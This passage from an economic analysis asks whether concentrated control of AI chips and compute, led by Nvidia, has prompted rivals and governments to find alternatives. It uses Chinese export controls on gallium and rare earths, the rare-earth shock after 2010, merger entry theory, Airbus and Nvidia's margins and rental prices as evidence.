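Chinese AI developers have also responded by using less compute. One of them, DeepSeek, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model used 2,048 H800 chips and would have cost about $5.6 million at ordinary rental prices, not counting earlier research and experiments. The connections between H800s were slow, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to reduce the delays. They also used a design that activates only part of the model for each word.

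DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that year that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, so the controls probably encouraged DeepSeek to find cheaper ways to train. But any developer would want cheaper training, and DeepSeek achieved it on Nvidia chips that had been legal to sell to China until October 2023. The training run used less than 2 per cent of the roughly 116,000 H800s that Chinese customers bought.

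More efficient training methods do not reduce a developer's need for compute for long, because the same methods produce a better model on a larger cluster. American developers can also copy published methods and use them on many more chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US government bars Nvidia from selling to China. If he is right, some of China's best-known AI developers still depend on Nvidia even as the country's chip market moves away from it.

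Developers can also save chips by publishing open-weight models. A company that lets others download its model does not have to supply the chips that run it, so it can gain users abroad without building data centres there. Chinese developers have other reasons to publish, such as attracting programmers and undercutting American competitors' prices. A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that developers now worry that Washington will restrict Chinese open models as well.

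### Gallium and rare earths

China controls materials that other countries need, much as the United States controls chips. On Akimitsu's concentration scale, gallium production scores about 9,800, close to the maximum, and rare-earth processing scores 8,100. China dominates because it built the refineries. Akimitsu found that deposits were less concentrated than refining for every mineral with reported reserves. Gallium is not rare and occurs in small amounts in aluminium ores.

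Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium in August 2023. It banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024, the day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, it required licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and some foreign car makers had to stop production within weeks. In October 2025 it announced a much wider rule, with special scrutiny of exports used to make advanced chips. The rule copied a feature of the American controls by covering some goods made abroad with Chinese materials. After Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce, China suspended that rule and the gallium ban for a year.

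These restrictions are a strong threat because they can halt production across many industries at once. They would not immediately stop TSMC from making AI processors, which are mostly silicon. Gallium is more important for power electronics, and rare-earth magnets for motors, disk drives and precision machinery.

China seems to have used its control of rare-earth magnets to loosen American chip controls at least once. In July 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that letting Nvidia sell the H20 chip again was part of a deal over the magnets. China then told its own companies not to buy the chip.

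## Did concentration cause the response, and has the response reduced it?

Companies and governments looked for alternatives to the leading suppliers of compute while the AI industry was growing faster than ever, so demand alone might explain much of what they did. Researchers would have to compare buyers who faced concentration with similar buyers who did not to isolate its effect. There are few such comparisons in the market for AI chips, but there are some in other industries. Researchers can also use prices to check whether new suppliers have made a difference.

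### Why the record does not settle the cause

Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, and the largest cloud companies' capital spending has since grown by about 70 per cent a year, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75 per cent, and the hyperscalers' share of the world's compute rose. The larger market, the high margin or customers' wish for independence could have attracted a company that started selling AI chips in 2024.

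A comparison industry with the same growth in demand but many suppliers would help show whether concentration caused the response. AI chips have no such comparison, because Nvidia has led since the market became large. The nearest substitute is the market for ordinary server processors. Amazon designs its own, Graviton, even though Intel and AMD compete for its orders. A company of Amazon's size is evidently willing to design chips even when no single supplier dominates.

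The timing also casts doubt on the claim that concentration caused the response. Most working alternatives to Nvidia, including Google's TPU, Huawei's Ascend and Amazon's Trainium, come from programmes that began before the AI boom, as did China's chip fund. The chips that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have announced or planned since the boom began exist in small numbers or not at all. Designing a chip takes years, so a response to Nvidia's recent dominance might not be visible yet. So far, concentration could mainly explain the faster growth of rivals that already existed.

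Caradonna, Miller and Sheu (2020), in *Mergers, Entry, and Consumer Welfare*, give an exact condition for saying that a merger caused a new company to enter a market, and it can be adapted to concentration in general. Let *F* be the newcomer's fixed cost, *Π_spread* the profit it would earn if several suppliers shared the market, and *Π_conc* the profit it would earn against one dominant supplier. Concentration causes the entry only if

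Π_spread < F ≤ Π_conc

A boom in demand can make concentration irrelevant to a newcomer's decision to enter, even if the decision once depended on it. Suppose entry has a fixed cost of $3 billion, and the newcomer would earn $2 billion before that cost in a market with several suppliers and $4 billion in a concentrated one. It enters only if the market is concentrated. If demand and both profits then double, the newcomer would earn $4 billion even in the market with several suppliers, so it would enter either way.

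### Tests that could separate the explanations

If concentrated control of compute causes the response, buyers should act soon after a shock such as an export ban, and those who depend most on one supplier should act first. Some should also accept a worse or more expensive chip to escape that control. If demand is the cause, entry should follow market growth, and the companies with the most money should lead.

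Willingness to pay more for an alternative chip shows a fear of losing supply, but this test misses buyers who want to escape high prices, because they will choose a cheaper chip. On the earlier estimates, for example, Amazon's Trainium3 saves about 14 per cent compared with an Nvidia GB200 priced at $53,000. If Nvidia earns its usual margin on the GB200, the chip costs about $13,400 to make. At a margin of 70 per cent it would sell for about $44,500, and Amazon's saving would disappear. The saving therefore depends on Nvidia's high margin, though that margin may come from a better product as well as from weak competition.

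The table applies the three tests to the main responses and grades the evidence that concentrated control caused each one.

| Response | Timing | Dependence on the leader | Extra cost accepted | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU | began in 2013, before any shock | low at the start | none, it saved money | weak |
| Amazon's Trainium | announced in 2020, grew with the boom | moderate | none, but the saving depends on Nvidia's margin | mixed |
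| OpenAI's and Meta's AMD orders | during a shortage | high | AMD's shares repay part of the price | mixed |
| Anthropic's plan to lease chips directly | no clear shock | high, since it rents from competitors | unknown | mixed |
| Growth of neoclouds | followed the shortage of 2023 | high, and Nvidia supports it | none | weak |
| UALink | no clear shock | AMD needs it most and uses it first | slower equipment | mixed |
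| Chinese purchases of Chinese chips | rose sharply after the H20 ban | high | over twice the price per H100e for Cambricon's chips | strong |
| China's chip fund | began in 2014, grew after later controls | high | large public spending | mixed |
| EU gigafactories | weeks after both the American tier rule and Stargate | high | dearer electricity | mixed |
| British, Indian and Canadian programmes | before the tier rule | high | some public spending | weak |

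Chinese companies could not legally buy the H20 during Washington's ban, so their purchases of domestic chips in those months do not show that they were willing to pay for independence. Beijing's later resistance to the H20 does show that it was prepared to make Chinese companies pay more for domestic chips. Beijing was responding to a state's power to forbid sales, and Nvidia's market share had little to do with it. The evidence from each of the commercial cases is mixed at best.

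### Rare earths after 2010

The best evidence from another industry comes from rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in small amounts in products like magnets, catalysts and lamps. In 2009 China mined 98 per cent of the world's supply. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent, and in September it reportedly stopped shipments to Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. Prices rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the metal, and stayed high for about five years.

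Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, used the episode as a natural experiment. They scored each manufacturing industry by how much of each metal it needed and how hard that metal was to replace, then compared high-scoring and low-scoring industries in the 50 largest economies before and after 2010. Patents and exports had grown at similar rates in both groups until 2010. To measure innovation, they collected about 30,000 patents that mentioned rare earths and used a language model to find those that helped industries use less of the metals or replace them.

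Outside China, industries one standard deviation more exposed to the restrictions produced 7.4 per cent more of these patents. Their exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster, or about 3 per cent over eight years. The researchers found no such gain inside China, where rare earths were still plentiful. A South Korean firm that patented a sensor without rare-earth magnets publicly cited the recent price rise as a reason. New patents fell back after 2015, when China lifted its quotas following a World Trade Organization ruling.

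The study is a working paper. Growing demand for electric cars and wind turbines might have produced some of the same patents. To account for this, Alfaro and colleagues controlled for each industry's total patents and for subsidies, and compared industries with their Chinese counterparts. The results persisted, and they meet the timing and dependence tests much better than anything in the AI chip market outside China.

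But most of the response came from users who found ways to use less, and new supply was slow. The Australian company Lynas opened a rare-earth processing plant in Malaysia in 2013, but the Malaysian government had approved it in 2007, three years before China's restrictions. California's Mountain Pass mine reopened, closed when its owner went bankrupt, and resumed work in 2018 with a Chinese company as a minority shareholder. China still does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth processing, though its share of mining has fallen to about 60 per cent. New companies can enter one stage of a supply chain and leave the next almost as concentrated as before, much as a new chip designer still needs TSMC to make its chips.

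Chinese AI developers under export controls are in a fairly similar position to the users of rare earths, because both lost access to an input that was hard to replace. DeepSeek's cheaper training methods resemble the patents that Alfaro and colleagues counted. However, a car maker needs only a little neodymium, so redesigning its motor solves most of its problem, while an AI developer can always use more compute to build a better model. Nvidia's commercial customers are much less like the users of rare earths, because they have faced price rises of around 15 per cent but have not lost access.

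French cotton spinning under Napoleon is a better comparison for Huawei and Cambricon. Alfaro and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Réka Juhász, which found that mechanised spinning grew more in the French regions where the blockade of trade with Britain had a greater effect. French spinners gained a protected home market, as Chinese chip designers have. But spinning machines were far easier to copy than ASML's lithography machines, so China's chip makers may not be able to expand as fast as their protected market would allow.

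### Entry after mergers

Competition authorities often have to judge whether a merger's higher prices will attract new competitors. Using models of price competition common in merger reviews, Caradonna and colleagues found that a merger would usually lose money if it attracted enough new competitors to leave customers as well off as before. Companies that merge to raise prices must therefore expect that new competitors will find it difficult to enter the market.

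The amount of entry needed to reverse a merger's price increases is also very large. Suppose two equal companies, each with 30 per cent of a market, merge and raise their prices. To bring all prices back down, a newcomer would have to win more than 30 per cent of the market and reduce the merged company's share from 60 to 30 per cent. A smaller newcomer could still offset some of the harm by giving customers more variety.

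Caradonna and colleagues applied the model to the merger of the American phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint. A court allowed the merger partly because it expected another company, DISH, to enter the market. In their simulations, a merger that caused DISH to enter lost money unless it also cut the merged company's costs a great deal. But with savings that large, the merger would not cause DISH to enter, because T-Mobile would be too strong a competitor. They concluded that if DISH was going to enter, it would have done so without the merger. The published version, by Caradonna, Miller and Sheu (2025), sets out which combinations of cost savings and entry would protect customers.

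Nvidia became dominant mostly by growing, so the result applies to it only by analogy. A company that keeps charging about four times its production cost presumably doesn't expect enough new competition to make that price a mistake. It might also think the shortage makes competition irrelevant for now.

Reviews of real mergers are less clear. In 2017 the British competition authority published a study, commissioned from KPMG, of eight mergers in markets including taxis, contact lenses and cinemas (CMA's *Entry and expansion in UK merger cases* (2017)). Officials had allowed these mergers because they expected competitors to enter or expand. According to the Cabinet Office's *Entry and Expansion in UK Merger Cases*, competitors did so enough in some cases but not in others, and the effect on prices was inconclusive. KPMG advised officials to pay more attention to the cost of entry and to whether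 existing competitors could expand (CMA's *Evaluations suggest ways to further improve merger review*).

Officials had expected competition to recover in these markets, so the mixed results are a reason for caution. But there are only eight cases, and they exclude mergers that authorities blocked. The businesses in these markets are also much easier to start than a chip company. Among compute suppliers, neoclouds resemble them most, since a neocloud can open with rented buildings, borrowed money and standard equipment.

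### Airbus and state-backed entry

Airbus shows what governments can achieve when they keep paying for a competitor. When France and West Germany founded it in 1970, American companies made most of the West's airliners. Britain and Spain joined later. The governments lent Airbus money for new aircraft, and it had to repay the loans only as the planes sold. Airbus delivered its first airliner in 1974 and overtook Boeing in annual deliveries for the first time in 2003. The governments wanted independence from American suppliers, but they also wanted jobs and an aircraft industry, so their motives are as hard to separate as those behind today's compute programmes.

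Airbus ended American control of the airliner market but did not create a market with many suppliers. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the 1980s, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997, leaving Boeing and Airbus as the two large manufacturers. Airbus gave airlines an alternative to Boeing, but it may have helped drive out Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas. A market with two equal firms has a concentration index of 5,000, compared with about 4,550 for AI chip design.

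China's support for its chip industry is the closest parallel to Airbus. Europe's gigafactories are a poor one because they buy foreign chips and design none. Airbus had two advantages that a state-backed chip maker lacks. An airliner design can sell for decades, while Nvidia now aims to replace its chips every year. Airbus could also buy American engines for its first aircraft, but SMIC cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines it needs. Even so, Airbus took 33 years to overtake Boeing.

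### Have Nvidia's margins fallen?

If new competitors were forcing Nvidia to charge less, its gross margin should be falling, but Nvidia (2025) and the company's results a year later show little change in it.

| Nvidia's financial period | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| Quarter to October 2024 | 74.6% |
| Quarter to July 2025 | 72.4% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | 73.4% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | 75.0% |
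| Quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% |
| Quarter to January 2027 (forecast) | 71–72% |
| Year to January 2028 (forecast) | 72–73% |

Nvidia's gross margin rose by 1.4 percentage points in the year to October 2026, while AMD's data-centre revenue almost doubled and Google began to sell TPUs for other companies' data centres. Nvidia's quarterly gross profit more than doubled over the same year, from about $42 billion to about $87 billion.

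Nvidia blames the forecast fall, which might otherwise look like a sign of competition, on the cost of memory. In August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, described "extreme pricing conditions" and said the increases had exceeded the company's expectations (NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Says Memory Pricing Beyond 'Expectations'*). Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is absorbing those costs on existing orders for now.

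A margin alone cannot confirm that explanation. At a margin of 74.8 per cent, a chip that sells for $100 costs $25.20 to make. At 71.5 per cent, it costs $28.50. Nvidia's margin would fall by that much if its costs rose by 13 per cent and its price stayed the same, or if it cut its price by about 12 per cent and its costs stayed the same.

Nvidia's plans to raise prices make the cost explanation more likely. If Nvidia adds exactly the extra $3.30 of cost to the price, the chip sells for $103.30 and Nvidia still makes $74.80 on it. The margin is then 72.4 per cent, which is within Nvidia's forecast for the year to January 2028. The forecast is therefore about what one would expect if competition did not reduce Nvidia's profit on each chip.

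The forecast depends on customers accepting the new prices, and Nvidia has an interest in sounding confident. When an analyst asked Kress in November whether Nvidia would take lower margins to defend its market share against custom chips, she mostly avoided the question. Akimitsu also cites the economist Chad Syverson's warning that estimates of market power from company accounts rest on strong assumptions. Gross margin leaves out research spending, for instance, and an average can hide discounts for the customers most able to leave.

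### Rental prices

Hourly rents reflect competition among the companies that own chips, which is separate from competition in chip design. When rents fell in 2024, more neoclouds were competing, but Nvidia was also shipping far more chips. Rents rose by about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May.

Rents on an existing chip should normally fall, because newer chips do the same work for less. Epoch AI estimates that cost-effectiveness improves by about 30 per cent a year. Demand from OpenAI and Anthropic probably pushed rents up instead. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second. Epoch AI also says Anthropic may be paying a large premium for Colossus 1.

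Chip owners gain directly from such a rise in rents. If a chip rented for $2 an hour, a 30 per cent increase would bring in about $5,300 more over a year of constant use, with no extra cost for the chip. Higher rents may therefore help neoclouds expand while also adding to the profits of the hyperscalers they compete with.

### How a shortage can hide the effect of entry

New suppliers can make compute cheaper than it would otherwise have been, even if its price still rises. Suppose that demand for compute doubles in a year and that the price is proportional to demand divided by supply. If only Nvidia expands, and supply grows by 40 per cent, the price rises by 43 per cent. If newcomers' chips bring the growth in supply to 60 per cent, the price rises by 25 per cent. Customers then pay an eighth less than they would have without the newcomers, though an observer who saw only the price rise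 might conclude that the newcomers had achieved nothing.

The newcomers might also have made their chips with memory and packaging that Nvidia would otherwise have used. In that case, total supply would have grown by about 40 per cent even without them, and the price would have been much the same. Whether new chip designers lower prices during a shortage therefore depends largely on whether they lead memory makers and TSMC to expand.

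A company can also sell out at a price below what its keenest customers would pay. Jensen Huang said in November 2025 that chips for cloud computing were "sold out", and a year later Kress said that demand was "far exceeding supply" (NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*). In that kind of market, a new supplier may shorten customers' wait for chips without changing Nvidia's prices, and that benefit wouldn't appear in Nvidia's margin or list prices.

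A fair test has to wait until customers can get the chips they want, and Nvidia expects the memory shortage to last until January 2028. The test would also need the prices customers actually pay, including the value of any shares, guarantees or investments that come with the chips. Researchers would have to subtract changes in the cost of memory and allow for differences in performance between chip generations.

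They would then need a comparison like the one in the study of rare earths. They could divide Nvidia's customers into those whose programs can run on TPUs and those who depend on CUDA, and follow both groups from before April 2026, when Alphabet announced that it would sell TPU hardware. If Nvidia raised its prices by 10 per cent for customers who could leave and by 15 per cent for similar customers who could not, competition from TPUs would be a likely reason for the difference.

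Even this comparison could mislead. Customers who can switch tend to be larger, and large customers get discounts anyway, so the comparison would have to be between customers of similar size. If Nvidia made up for a discount to one group by charging the other more, as is possible in Katz's model, the price gap would also exaggerate what customers as a whole had gained. Only Nvidia and its customers know these prices, but the US Justice Department could demand them in its inquiry into how Nvidia sells its chips.
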